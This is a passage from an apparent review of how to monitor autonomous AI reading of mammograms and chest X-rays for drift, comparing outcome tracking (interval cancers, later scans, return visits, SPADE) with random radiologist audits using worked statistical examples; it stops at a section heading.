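The review recommends a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, in which people supervise the algorithm and step in when something goes wrong, instead of checking every result. When a signal crosses its threshold, an alert passes up through several levels of staff, who investigate whether the fault lies in the algorithm, the data or the connections between hospital systems.

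In one example, a scanner received a software update in week 6. The divergence crossed its limit in week 7, and in week 8 staff paused the algorithm for that scanner while they corrected how its images were prepared. They retested the algorithm before restarting it, and the divergence was back to normal by week 10.

In this scheme, people therefore still review the uncertain examinations, find the cause of each alert, read the scans during a pause and decide when to restart. The retest also needs examinations with known diagnoses, because a normal divergence shows only that the algorithm's output resembles the baseline.

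*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes software that estimates accuracy without labels such as diagnoses, tracks how uncertain the estimate has become, and automatically requests labels for selected cases once the uncertainty passes a limit. The tests covered gradual changes, including those in school yearbook portraits across decades, but not sudden ones like a scanner upgrade.

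## The case for patient outcomes: cancers found between screening rounds

Software that estimates accuracy from an algorithm's scores has to predict diagnoses that doctors haven't made yet. Supporters of outcome tracking prefer to use the diagnoses themselves, because changes to the scanner or software can't alter a pathology report. They would check whether women whose mammograms the algorithm cleared develop breast cancer over the next few years.

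Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, are already an established measure of this kind in breast screening. They are usually more aggressive than the cancers screening finds. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) followed 429 Swedish women with interval cancers for three to nine years, and 35 of them died of the disease or had cancer that had spread.

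Interval cancers provide evidence about all the examinations an algorithm cleared, whereas an audit covers only a sample. They also include cancers that a radiologist would have missed. But a programme has to find them and then work out which ones the algorithm could have caught.

### Counting interval cancers

A woman who finds a lump after a normal screening result goes to her doctor, and the screening service may never hear of it. Programmes usually solve this by registry linkage, matching their lists of women with normal results against a register of cancer diagnoses. In Norway, the national cancer registry also runs the screening programme (*Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer*). In Northern Ireland, staff pick up most interval cancers at the meetings where specialists discuss new patients (Davis, *Regional Interval Cancer Protocol*).

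England's official guidance, *Breast screening*, fixes the calculation so that services can compare their results:

interval cancer rate = 1,000 × (women with an invasive cancer within 36 months of a normal screen) / (eligible women screened that year)

England's interval cancer rate is about 3 per 1,000. Norway counts cancers within 24 months. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025) counted them within 12 months at an American hospital and found 148 after 184,935 mammograms, or 0.8 per 1,000. Interval cancer rates can't be used to rank the three countries, because a longer counting period gives more cancers time to appear.

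Programme sensitivity puts interval cancers next to the cancers that screening found:

programme sensitivity = screen-detected cancers / (screen-detected cancers + interval cancers)

English screening finds about 9 cancers per 1,000 women, which gives a programme sensitivity of 9/12, or 75%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports 69.9% to 71.7% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 97% for the example programme's algorithm, which covers only cancers that a good reader could see on the mammogram. Programme sensitivity also counts cancers that were invisible or not yet present on the day of screening.

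### Sorting missed cancers from new ones

Most interval cancers don't result from reading errors, so a programme has to review the earlier mammograms to find the ones that do. Under the English guidance, at least two reviewers independently examine these mammograms without seeing the diagnostic images and record anything suspicious. They then use the diagnostic images to check whether the cancer appeared in the suspicious area. About 80% of English interval cancers show nothing on the earlier mammogram, 13% show signs so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and 7% show signs that most readers would have caught.

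Reviews elsewhere give very different proportions. In Lång and colleagues' Swedish study, two radiologists judged 61% of the cancers invisible on the earlier mammogram, 26% barely visible and 13% missed. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, classed 31% of 119 Swiss interval cancers as potentially missed. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, cite a systematic review in which the share radiologists had missed ranged from 4% to 40%.

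Much of that spread comes from how people review the images. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers called more of them suspicious than reviewers who saw the same images during routine work. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* describes a Norwegian study that combined blind and informed review. Five radiologists first read 110 old examinations blind. The team classed the 53 in which all five saw nothing as truly negative, then discussed the other 57 knowing the diagnosis.

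For monitoring, using the same review method throughout matters more than which method the programme chooses. If the example programme had 180 interval cancers and its reviewers went from classifying them in the English proportions to the Swedish ones, the number with visible signs would rise from 36 to about 70 even if the algorithm had not changed.

Lång and colleagues raise the possibility of using an algorithm as the reviewer, since it has no hindsight. An algorithm that reports on its own cannot review its own misses, because it would give those mammograms the same scores again. A different product might do better, though two products can share a weakness. Outcome tracking therefore still needs human readers, but very few of them. Two reviewers each reading 222 old mammograms a year make 444 readings, compared with the 60,000 examinations that the example programme's algorithm clears.

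### Running an algorithm on the earlier mammograms

Many research groups have run an algorithm on the last normal mammogram before an interval cancer, to see what it would have flagged. UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms* summarises UCLA radiologists' 2026 review of this work. The share of interval cancers that an algorithm could identify ranged from about 5% to 78%.

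The choice of threshold explains part of this. Lång and colleagues used Transpara and counted a cancer only if it was visible in hindsight and the software had marked the right spot. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used data from ten Norwegian centres and counted any high score. RSNA describes a British study that used Mirai, which predicts future cancer risk.

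| Share of all women flagged | Sweden: visible and correctly marked | Norway: any high score | UK: any high risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7% | 8.1% | 3.6% |
| 4% (Sweden) or 5% (UK) | 11.2% | – | 14.5% |
| 10% | 19.3% | 38% | 26.1% |

Different denominators explain more of the headline range, which makes the studies seem to disagree more than they do. Moshina and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Transpara correctly marked 78% of 120 interval cancers, all of which already had its top score. That study appears to be *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, which drew its cases from 305 interval cancers. The correctly marked cancers were about 31% of all 305. Moshina and colleagues' own figure is 35% for 46 interval cancers in Bergen, and Diagnostic Imaging's *Reducing the Interval Breast Cancer Rate of Screening DBT* gives 32.6% for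 224 American women.

Even when the AI marks a cancer correctly, the woman may not be diagnosed earlier. The Bergen team excluded cancers that its radiologists could barely see or could not see at all, because a radiologist would probably not have recalled those women. This lowered the share from 35% to 22%. The UCLA reviewers make the same point about the whole literature and want prospective studies that measure patient outcomes.

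These studies test whether software can catch cancers that radiologists missed, whereas the worry with autonomous reporting is that software will miss cancers that radiologists would have caught. But one of their results is useful for monitoring. In Bergen, 41% of the interval cancers had Transpara scores of 1 to 7, which a triage scheme would normally clear. Under such a scheme, a radiologist would have read the rest. (Google's algorithm, in the study by Kelly and colleagues, flagged 25.0% of interval cancers.) A programme that records every score can therefore split its interval cancers into those the algorithm cleared and those a radiologist read, which makes the algorithm's errors much easier to see.

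### The MASAI trial

The main outcome of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, was interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,915 women screened between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read the examinations of half the women, as is standard. For the other half, an algorithm sorted the examinations by risk. One radiologist read those at low or intermediate risk, and two read those at high risk. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

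| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers, approximate number | 82 | 93 |
| Of these, invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Of these, stage T2 or higher (mostly over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The team set a non-inferiority margin of 20% in advance, so AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of double reading. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading passed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper from an expert panel, notes that the 12% reduction was not statistically significant.

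Although the trial included more than 100,000 women, its result depended on about 175 interval cancers. The two groups differed by 11, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13. By the usual approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit above 1.2, and the trial would have missed its target. A 20% margin is also wide for monitoring. If half the extra misses from Fault B appeared as interval cancers, the example programme's rate would rise by 12%, which is within the margin of a trial like MASAI.

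MASAI also gives a rough idea of how many missed cancers surface in time to be counted. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. Since the trial assigned women at random, radiologists in the double-reading group should have overlooked about that many. But that group had only 0.21 more interval cancers per 1,000 (confidence interval 0.28 fewer to 0.70 more), according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. This suggests that about 15% of the overlooked cancers turned up within two years, or about half at the upper limit of the interval. Many of the rest were probably growing slowly enough to wait for the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. The cancers in the example programme are easier to see than ones that two radiologists overlooked, so more of them may surface early, but it would be rash to assume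 that they all do.

At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram in the trial, so it did not test autonomous reporting. The software cut the reading work by 44% in the AI group. The favourable interval cancer rate came from radiologists working with software, so it does not directly estimate outcomes for women whose mammograms nobody reads.

### Interval cancers in the example programme

Suppose the example programme invites women every two years and normally has 180 interval cancers among the 100,000 women it screens in a year. That is 1.8 per 1,000, close to the rate in MASAI's double-reading group. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √180, or about 13. Fault B adds 42 visible cancers a year to the cleared examinations. If all of them cause symptoms before the next round, the count rises to 222, just over three standard deviations above normal. If half do, it rises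 to 201, or 1.6 standard deviations above normal. At MASAI's 15%, it would rise by only about six, too few to distinguish from chance.

The programme can get more information from the same cancers in three ways. It can calculate programme sensitivity, which also reflects the fall in cancers found at screening. It can count only the interval cancers that the algorithm cleared, about 72 in a normal year if Bergen's proportion of roughly 40% holds. Or it can count only the interval cancers that reviewers judge visible on the earlier mammogram, about 36 if the English proportions hold.

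| Measure | Normal year | Fault B, all 42 surface | Fault B, half surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interval cancers | 180 | 222 (3.1) | 201 (1.6) |
| Programme sensitivity | 79.0% | 74.2% (3.5) | 76.0% (2.2) |
| Interval cancers the algorithm cleared | 72 | 114 (4.9) | 93 (2.5) |
| Interval cancers visible on review | 36 | 78 (7.0) | 57 (3.5) |

The review row gives the clearest signal because it excludes the cancers no reader could have seen, which make up most of the background. It also depends most on reviewers keeping to the same standard. All four rows assume the programme knows its normal level exactly. If it can compare only with the year before, the figures in the first row fall to 2.2 and 1.1 standard deviations.

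Even so, outcomes reveal a fault that barely changes the scores. Detecting Fault B would take 54 years of screening with the normal-call rate, but about a year and a half with a chart of cancers found at screening.

Interval cancers take years to count. If the fault begins on 1 January, the last women screened that year have their mammograms in December and reach the end of their two-year interval three years after the fault began. By then, the algorithm has cleared 126 visible cancers that it would previously have passed to a radiologist. In England, where the interval is three years, the wait is four years and the algorithm has cleared 168 such cancers. Linkage and review add more time. The last woman joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared at the end of January 2026. In August 2025, radiologists in Bergen reviewed the interval cancers from screening in 2018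 and 2019.

### What else changes the count

The number of interval cancers can change for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, such as the time between screening rounds. When a service falls behind with its invitations, cancers that the next mammogram would have found appear as lumps instead. The English rules deal with this by including only cancers that appear within 36 months of screening in the rate, although services review any that appear within 40 months.

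Breast density has a large effect on the number of interval cancers. Dense tissue hides tumours on a mammogram, and 80% of the women with interval cancers in Lång and colleagues' study had dense breasts. A programme that started inviting younger women, whose breasts tend to be denser, would probably have more interval cancers however well its algorithm worked. The effect of switching to tomosynthesis, a mammogram made up of thin slices, is harder to predict. Moshina and colleagues note that some studies found fewer interval cancers with it, some found no difference and one found more.

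Other tests can lower the number of interval cancers and so hide a fault in the algorithm. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that offered an MRI scan to women with a normal mammogram and an algorithm score in the top 6.9%. These scans find cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later. But the cancers a drifting algorithm misses are among women with low scores, who would not get the scan. Total interval cancers could therefore fall while the number among cleared examinations rose, and a programme that tracked only the total would mistake this for an improvement.

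There are also too few interval cancers to show where a fault is. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports 208 interval cancers in eleven years at a Norwegian hospital, or about 19 a year. Each of the example programme's ten machines would have 18 a year. If Fault B affected one machine, it would add about four, or one standard deviation.

Counting only the cancers that reviewers judge visible would help less in finding one faulty machine than in monitoring the whole programme. Each machine would normally have three or four such cancers a year, and the faulty one would have about eight. But in roughly one year out of four, at least one of ten healthy machines would also reach eight by chance. This is a serious weakness because the recorded faults in Scotland, London and St. Gallen involved particular machines or their software.

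### Shortening the wait

A programme can get an earlier signal by counting only the cancers that appear within 12 months of the mammogram, which made up 43% of interval cancers in Lång and colleagues' study. The example programme would have a complete 12-month count for the first year's group two years after the fault began, a year earlier than the full count. It would expect 77 cancers and might see 95. That difference is about two standard deviations, a weaker signal than the full count gives.

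The early cancers are probably also the more informative ones. In Bergen, 17 of the 19 cancers that were invisible on the earlier mammogram surfaced in the second year. In the American study, which stopped at 12 months, reviewers classed only 6% of the interval cancers as truly new and another 24% as hidden from mammography, while 43% were reading errors or had faint signs that a reader could have acted on. Going by the English proportions, reviewers would expect about 15 of the example programme's early cancers to be visible on the earlier mammogram. They might find 33, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance. By then, though, the algorithm would have cleared 84 extra cancers.

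Faster reporting from clinics removes some of the remaining delay. *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour*, a toolkit for English services, tells the clinic that diagnoses a cancer to ask the woman whether she has had screening in the past three years and to send the new images to the screening service. The service should then complete its review within six months. A programme with autonomous reporting could also check whether the algorithm had cleared the earlier mammogram. A single case would prove little, because the algorithm clears 21 visible cancers in a normal year, but several close together would be worth investigating before any registry had reported.

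Missed cancers that cause no symptoms are found at the next mammogram, if at all. Screening has an advantage over most other imaging because the same people come back on a schedule. Norway's national review covered cancers found at the next round as well as interval cancers, and *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* explains that Australian researchers treat both as possible misses that need careful review. The screening programme diagnoses the next-round cancers itself, so it doesn't have to wait for a registry.

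Counting next-round cancers would not reveal Fault B, since the 21 that stayed silent would be too few to stand out among nearly 700. Reviewing all the earlier mammograms would not be enough either. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* reports that 20% to 30% of cancers have visible signs on an earlier mammogram. That would be 136 to 204 of the example programme's cancers, and another 21 would be an increase of less than two standard deviations. The programme would have to review only the earlier mammograms that the algorithm had cleared.

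Unlike counting interval cancers, this check relies on the algorithm to pass the woman's second mammogram to a radiologist. Her tumour will usually have grown in two years, which makes the algorithm more likely to do so, but if it cannot recognise her type of tumour, it may clear her again.

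## The case for patient outcomes: later scans, return visits and missed diagnoses

Unlike screening programmes, hospitals have no schedule for bringing back patients X-rayed after a fall or for a cough. An algorithm might miss anything from a broken wrist to a lung tumour in these patients. Supporters of outcome tracking argue that a missed injury or disease still tends to leave evidence in medical records, which a hospital can search for.

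### Later scans

The earliest sign of a missed diagnosis is often a second scan that contradicts the cleared one. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial algorithm on chest X-rays from four Danish hospitals. The algorithm cleared one X-ray with a critical finding, from a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a CT scan five hours later showed pneumonia. The hospital had also reported the X-ray as normal, so comparing the algorithm's result with the radiology report would not have revealed the miss.

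A hospital could match every cleared X-ray with any CT report from the following weeks and use a language model to pick out the contradictions. CT shows much more than an X-ray, though, so somebody has to check whether the finding was visible on the original image, as with interval cancers.

The larger weakness is that only some patients have a second scan. *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes* (Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,129 people in Leeds who had a GP-requested chest X-ray in the year before a lung cancer diagnosis. The first X-ray was negative in 376 of them (17.7%). Only 98 of these had another GP-requested X-ray before the diagnosis, and 30 of those were negative too. Repeat X-rays therefore suggested an abnormality in 68 of the 376, fewer than one in five. As with repeat mammograms, the algorithm might clear the second X-ray too, but the hospital could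 prevent this with little extra work by sending every repeat to a radiologist.

Repeat films are more useful for fractures. If doctors still suspect a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, after a normal film, they often order another a week or two later. But a fresh break there may not show on the first film, so a fracture on the second doesn't prove that the algorithm missed anything.

### Return visits

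Patients with a missed fracture, pneumonia or bleed may return to the emergency department within days. Hospitals already record these visits, but *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* points out that the total number of return visits is a poor guide to mistakes. People also come back because a sprain is slow to heal or their asthma has flared up.

Some hospitals use trigger tools, which search patient records for events such as an unexpected return and flag those records for review. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* describes these tools as too sensitive because many of the records they flag contain no lapse in care. Mahajan, Singh and colleagues, in *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, acknowledge that triggers also find only a narrow range of errors. An imaging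 department can be more selective by counting only returns that end in a diagnosis the cleared scan should have shown, such as a fracture of the scanned bone.

### Queries, complaints and claims

The doctor who ordered the scan may dispute the AI's reading within hours. Emergency doctors often look at the images themselves, and they know where the patient has pain. Logging their queries would cost a hospital almost nothing and could reveal a sudden, obvious fault faster than any registry.

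Formal corrections to radiology reports are too rare to reveal much. Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*, searched 13 million radiology reports of all kinds, written at several hospitals from 1999 to 2021, and found 3,469 chest X-ray reports with an addendum, a note added later. After a radiologist excluded typing errors and similar repairs, addenda for 279 patients concerned a missed finding or the wrong side of the body, which is about a dozen patients a year. Some of those corrections probably began with a radiologist noticing the error, which cannot happen if no radiologist opens the images.

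Complaints and legal claims arrive later still, and they over-represent the most harmful cases. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that studies of closed malpractice claims tended to cover more harmful errors. About 30% of malpractice claims concern diagnostic errors, according to *Monitoring Diagnostic Safety Risks in Emergency Departments*, yet most such errors are never reported. A claim can prompt a useful investigation of one X-ray, but a hospital that waited for claims to increase would detect drift years too late.

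### Matching a symptom with a later diagnosis

A lung cancer diagnosis within a year of a cleared chest X-ray is the closest equivalent to an interval cancer. Some patients would develop lung cancer after a normal X-ray even if the algorithm were working perfectly, so the hospital has to know how many of these cases to expect.

*Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)* (Liberman and Newman-Toker, 2018) proposes a method for detecting diagnostic errors using records that hospitals and insurers already keep. The method pairs a symptom with a dangerous disease that doctors might mistake for something harmless, then checks whether the disease follows the symptom more often than expected. The main example is dizziness and stroke. An emergency doctor may send a dizzy patient home with a diagnosis of inner-ear trouble when the real cause is a small stroke, and a major stroke may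 follow within weeks.

The analysis runs in two directions:

- **Look-back** starts with the disease. Among about 190,000 people admitted with a stroke, emergency visits for supposedly harmless dizziness were unusually common in the preceding 14 days. Visits for back or abdominal pain were not.
- **Look-forward** starts with the symptom. Among about 30,000 people sent home with supposedly harmless dizziness, stroke admissions were unusually common over the next 30 days, while heart attacks stayed at their normal rate.

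The comparisons with back pain and heart attacks are controls. If the only difference were that dizzy patients were less healthy than other people, they should have had more heart attacks too. The timing is also evidence of missed diagnoses, because the extra strokes cluster soon after the visit, as strokes do after an untreated small stroke.

For autonomous reporting, the cleared scan replaces the harmless diagnosis. A hospital could pair a cleared head CT with a later admission for brain haemorrhage, or a cleared wrist film with a later fracture diagnosis. SPADE suits such conditions because they tend to get worse quickly. Liberman and Newman-Toker warn that cancer needs a more complex analysis because it develops more slowly and has vaguer symptoms. They suggest adding other clues, such as extra GP visits in the six months before diagnosis.

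### A worked example for lung cancer

A hypothetical hospital X-rays 40,000 people a year, all over 50 with symptoms such as a persistent cough. Its algorithm clears 10,000 of them.

The hospital could again use data from Leeds for a first estimate of how many cancers to expect. Bradley, Hatton and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating lung cancer risk from chest X-ray and symptoms*, analysed X-rays that people over 50 with symptoms had requested themselves. Radiologists reported 8,043 of the X-rays as negative, and 28 of those (0.35%) were followed by a lung cancer diagnosis within a year. At that rate, the hospital should expect about 35 lung cancers within a year among its 10,000 cleared patients. The count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √35, or about 6.

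The Leeds figures also imply about 380 cancers a year that a radiologist would flag. If a fault made the algorithm clear an extra 6% of these, the same loss of sensitivity as Fault B in the breast screening example, it would miss about 23 more cancers a year.

| | No fault | Fault, all 23 diagnosed within a year | Fault, 12 diagnosed within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cancers | 35 | 35 | 35 |
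| Observed cancers | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Observed / expected | 1.0 | 1.66 | 1.34 |
| Standard deviations above expected | 0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Either result would justify an investigation only if 35 is the right number to expect. The Leeds rate has a confidence interval of 0.22% to 0.48%, so the expected number could be anywhere from 22 to 48, and 47 cancers might be normal. The expected number may also be lower than 35 because the algorithm clears only the X-rays it scores as most clearly normal, which should contain fewer cancers than all those a radiologist calls negative.

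The hospital can get a better figure by running the algorithm on its own X-rays from earlier years. It would then count all the lung cancers diagnosed within a year in patients whose X-rays the algorithm would have cleared, including any that radiologists caught at the time. At the Leeds rate, five years of X-rays would yield about 175 such cancers, enough to estimate the expected number with a standard error of about 8%.

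It should also count an unrelated disease, such as bowel cancer, in the same patients. If bowel cancer also increased, the more likely explanation is that the patients had become older or that record-keeping had changed.

Another check is to look back at the roughly 500 lung cancers diagnosed within a year of an X-ray at this hospital and calculate the share that the algorithm had cleared. That share would normally be 7%, rising to 11% if all 23 extra misses were found. Unlike the count of 35, it would not change merely because lung cancer had become more common.

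Timing is less helpful for identifying missed cancers than missed strokes. In Leeds, 28 cancers were diagnosed in the first year after a negative X-ray and 29 in the second, so there is no early cluster that would distinguish the missed ones. If an algorithm began to label X-rays with visible tumours as negative, the first-year figure would probably rise more than the second-year figure, so the two are worth tracking separately.

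The wait is shorter than for interval cancers but still long. The count for the first faulty year is complete two years after the fault began, and by then the algorithm has missed 46 extra cancers. Rolling totals would shorten the wait if the missed cancers were diagnosed early, but in the 2021 Leeds study, people whose first X-ray was negative waited a median of 204 days for a diagnosis, compared with 43 days after a positive one.

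Liberman and Newman-Toker recommend at least 50 to 100 outcome events. This hospital would need 17 months to three years to collect that many, and longer if its algorithm cleared fewer X-rays. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* estimates that an algorithm would reduce radiologists' chest X-ray reporting by 15%. At that share, the hospital would clear 6,000 patients a year and expect only 21 lung cancers among them.

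### Evidence from chest X-rays

In the Danish study, three chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the 1,529 X-rays abnormal. The algorithm cleared 130 X-rays as normal, including ten that the radiologists had judged abnormal. The missed findings included pneumonia. RSNA describes the others as very subtle and unremarkable, such as an extra rib in the neck and slight wear in the spine. The hospitals' radiology reports identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 99.1% for the algorithm.

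This is a good result for the algorithm, but it also shows a limit of outcome tracking. Nine of the ten misses would probably never have sent anyone back to hospital, so tracking outcomes would not detect a doubling of such misses.

Plesner's group later examined how the choice of threshold affects the kind of finding missed. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) covers 1,961 patients, 1,231 of whom had a remarkable X-ray, meaning one with a finding worth reporting. The algorithm could clear 24.5% of the unremarkable X-rays at a sensitivity of 99.9% and 52.7% at 98.0%.

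The team also lowered the algorithm's sensitivity to 87.2%, the same as the radiology reports. Both then missed the same number of X-rays, but 27 of the algorithm's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists taking the patient's circumstances into account. An algorithm whose sensitivity drifted down to a radiologist's level could therefore do more harm than the radiologist.

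A small drift could make an algorithm miss a cancer. In one published example, a 67-year-old woman had a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, and her radiologist referred her for CT. The algorithm flagged her X-ray at the 99.0% threshold but missed it at the 98.0% one. If a new X-ray machine had lowered the scores by the difference between those thresholds, the algorithm would have missed the tumour at the 99.0% threshold too.

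Larger tests give less detail about the misses. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a study of 82,761 chest X-ray reports in Birmingham, England. ChestLink called 9,821 X-rays normal with high confidence. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of these, and the researchers considered 15 of those cases clinically significant. Oxipit (2022) announced that ChestLink had missed no critical findings in 10,000 X-rays from primary care in Oulu, Finland.

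All these studies judged the algorithm against radiologists' readings or reports. No published study appears to follow patients after an algorithm has cleared their chest X-rays without a radiologist, although ChestLink has been certified since 2022. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a clinic in Kaunas uses the product in check-ups for employees and drivers and performs 110,000 chest examinations a year. Matching the clinic's cleared patients with later cancer diagnoses would be a reasonable start, though people attending routine check-ups are healthier than those with symptoms. For fracture films, a hospital would have to build its own baseline from patients whose films radiologists had reported as normal.

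### Patients who go elsewhere

Patients who feel let down by one hospital may go to another, and those the hospital most needs to hear about may be the most likely to leave. Liberman and Newman-Toker cite a study across five American health systems in which 25% of patients who returned to an emergency department went to a different system. Among people whose brain haemorrhage an emergency department had missed, 37% returned to a different hospital.

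If the invented hospital lost 37% of its lung cancer diagnoses in this way, it would expect 22 a year and see about 37 after the fault. The ratio would still be 1.66, but the excess would fall from 3.9 standard deviations to 3.1. This supports Liberman and Newman-Toker's argument that a hospital with incomplete records can still follow its own trend. The trend becomes misleading if the share of patients who leave changes, for instance because a new clinic opens nearby.

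Linked regional records are the better way to follow patients who go to other hospitals. Liberman and Newman-Toker point to the Chesapeake region's health information exchange, which pools records from separate hospitals, and to Kaiser Permanente, an American insurer and care provider that can track its members when they use outside hospitals. For cancer, a registry already does much of this tracking. The Leeds researchers, who relied on a single hospital trust's database, had to assume that nobody moved away before their diagnosis.

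### Harmless misses and trusting doctors

Many missed findings never lead to an event that can be counted. Fewer than 20% of people with a minor or temporary stroke have a major one within 90 days, so Liberman and Newman-Toker estimate that there are at least five diagnostic errors for every one that SPADE would detect through a later stroke. They accept this undercount because SPADE is meant to measure harm. It is a bigger problem for detecting drift, because even harmless misses can be an early sign of a fault that will later cause harmful ones.

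*Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* notes that SPADE's results are also hard to interpret for an individual patient. Liberman and Newman-Toker consider the numbers too small to give feedback to individual doctors. As with interval cancers, the numbers would often be too small to identify one faulty machine.

The most troubling possibility is that doctors stop questioning reports marked normal. A GP who trusts the algorithm may not order the CT or repeat X-ray that would reveal its mistake. If the number of misses rises by half while the share confirmed by later tests falls by a third, the hospital finds as many misses as before. The chest X-ray studies can't show whether this happens, because they tested the algorithm on past X-rays and no doctor acted on its reports.

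A hospital can watch for the problem by tracking how often doctors order another scan after a cleared one. A fall in that rate would be a sign that the count of contradictions had become less reliable. Following patients for two years instead of one would also help with missed cancers, since a tumour that a trusting doctor overlooks for 14 months would still be counted, but it would delay the results by another year.

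## The case for continued human reading: random and targeted audits

Registries and return visits reveal a missed disease only after it makes the patient ill or a later test happens to find it. A radiologist who reads a mammogram the algorithm has cleared can find a missed cancer within days, while the woman still feels well. Supporters of sampling audits therefore want radiologists to keep reading a sample of the studies the algorithm clears for as long as it is in use.

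*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes the simplest form of audit, in which radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the algorithm has called normal. The paper suggests that such X-rays could also help radiologists, who may lose their sense of what a normal film looks like if they see only abnormal ones, and trainees, who need normal films to learn from.

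The statistical argument for random audits rests on the formula for measured sensitivity, F / (F + vM), where v is the share of the algorithm's misses that anyone verifies. In routine care v is unknown, but in a random audit the programme sets it. If radiologists read a random 5% of the cleared examinations and find every cancer in them, v is 5%, and each cancer they find represents 20 among all the cleared examinations. This works whatever caused the misses, including causes that nobody thought to monitor.

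Some experience from the Mayo Clinic supports the argument. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms it built, most of which outline organs or process images. Automatic counts immediately showed when two had stopped receiving scans, in one case because someone had renamed a scan series. But the team relies on people to notice when an algorithm runs normally and produces a wrong answer.

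### How much a random sample can show

An audit that finds no missed cancers only puts an upper limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n readings is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 readings without a missed cancer, the rate could still be as high as about 1 per 1,000. That would mean 60 missed cancers among the example programme's 60,000 cleared examinations, almost as many as the 63 after Fault B, so the audit would only just rule out a tripling of the misses.

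In practice the programme would expect to find a few cancers and would need an alarm threshold. The table compares two audit sizes.

| | 3,000 readings a year | 9,000 readings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cleared examinations | 5% | 15% |
| Cancers expected before the fault | 1.05 | 3.15 |
| Cancers expected after Fault B | 3.15 | 9.45 |
| Alarm at | 4 or more | 7 or more |
| Chance of a false alarm in a year | 2% | 4% |
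| Chance of catching Fault B in a year | 39% | 83% |

The smaller audit would take two to three years, on average, to catch Fault B. A chart of the cancers found at screening would take about a year and a half and needs no extra reading, although it assumes that cancer has not become more or less common among the women screened. A purely random audit has to be large to be faster than the chart, and 9,000 readings are 15% of the reading that the algorithm saves.

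The audit's estimate of sensitivity is also rough. Suppose the radiologists find one cancer in 3,000 readings. The estimate would then be 20 misses for the year and a sensitivity of about 97%. But the 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from almost zero to 5.6, so there could be as many as 111 misses and the sensitivity could be as low as 86%.

All these figures assume that the auditors find every cancer. The first reader in the Scottish study flagged 86% of the cancers found at screening. If the auditors did equally well, they would find 2.7 cancers after Fault B instead of 3.15, and the smaller audit would catch the fault in 29% of years instead of 39%. If they found only two in three, it would catch the fault in 16% of years. That detection rate is possible because cancers that an algorithm misses may also be hard for people to see.

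Audits need fewer readings where misses are more common. AuntMinnie reports that 0.15% of cleared X-rays in the Birmingham chest X-ray study had a clinically significant discrepancy, about four times the example programme's rate of missed cancers. At that rate, 3,000 readings a year would normally find four or five such cases, and nearly 14 if the rate tripled. An alarm set at ten or more would catch the change in 88% of years, with a false alarm about once in 50 years. But a second person would have more disagreements to settle, about 130 in 3,000 readings if the auditors disagreed with the algorithm as often as the Birmingham clinicians did.

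### Reading where the misses are likely to be

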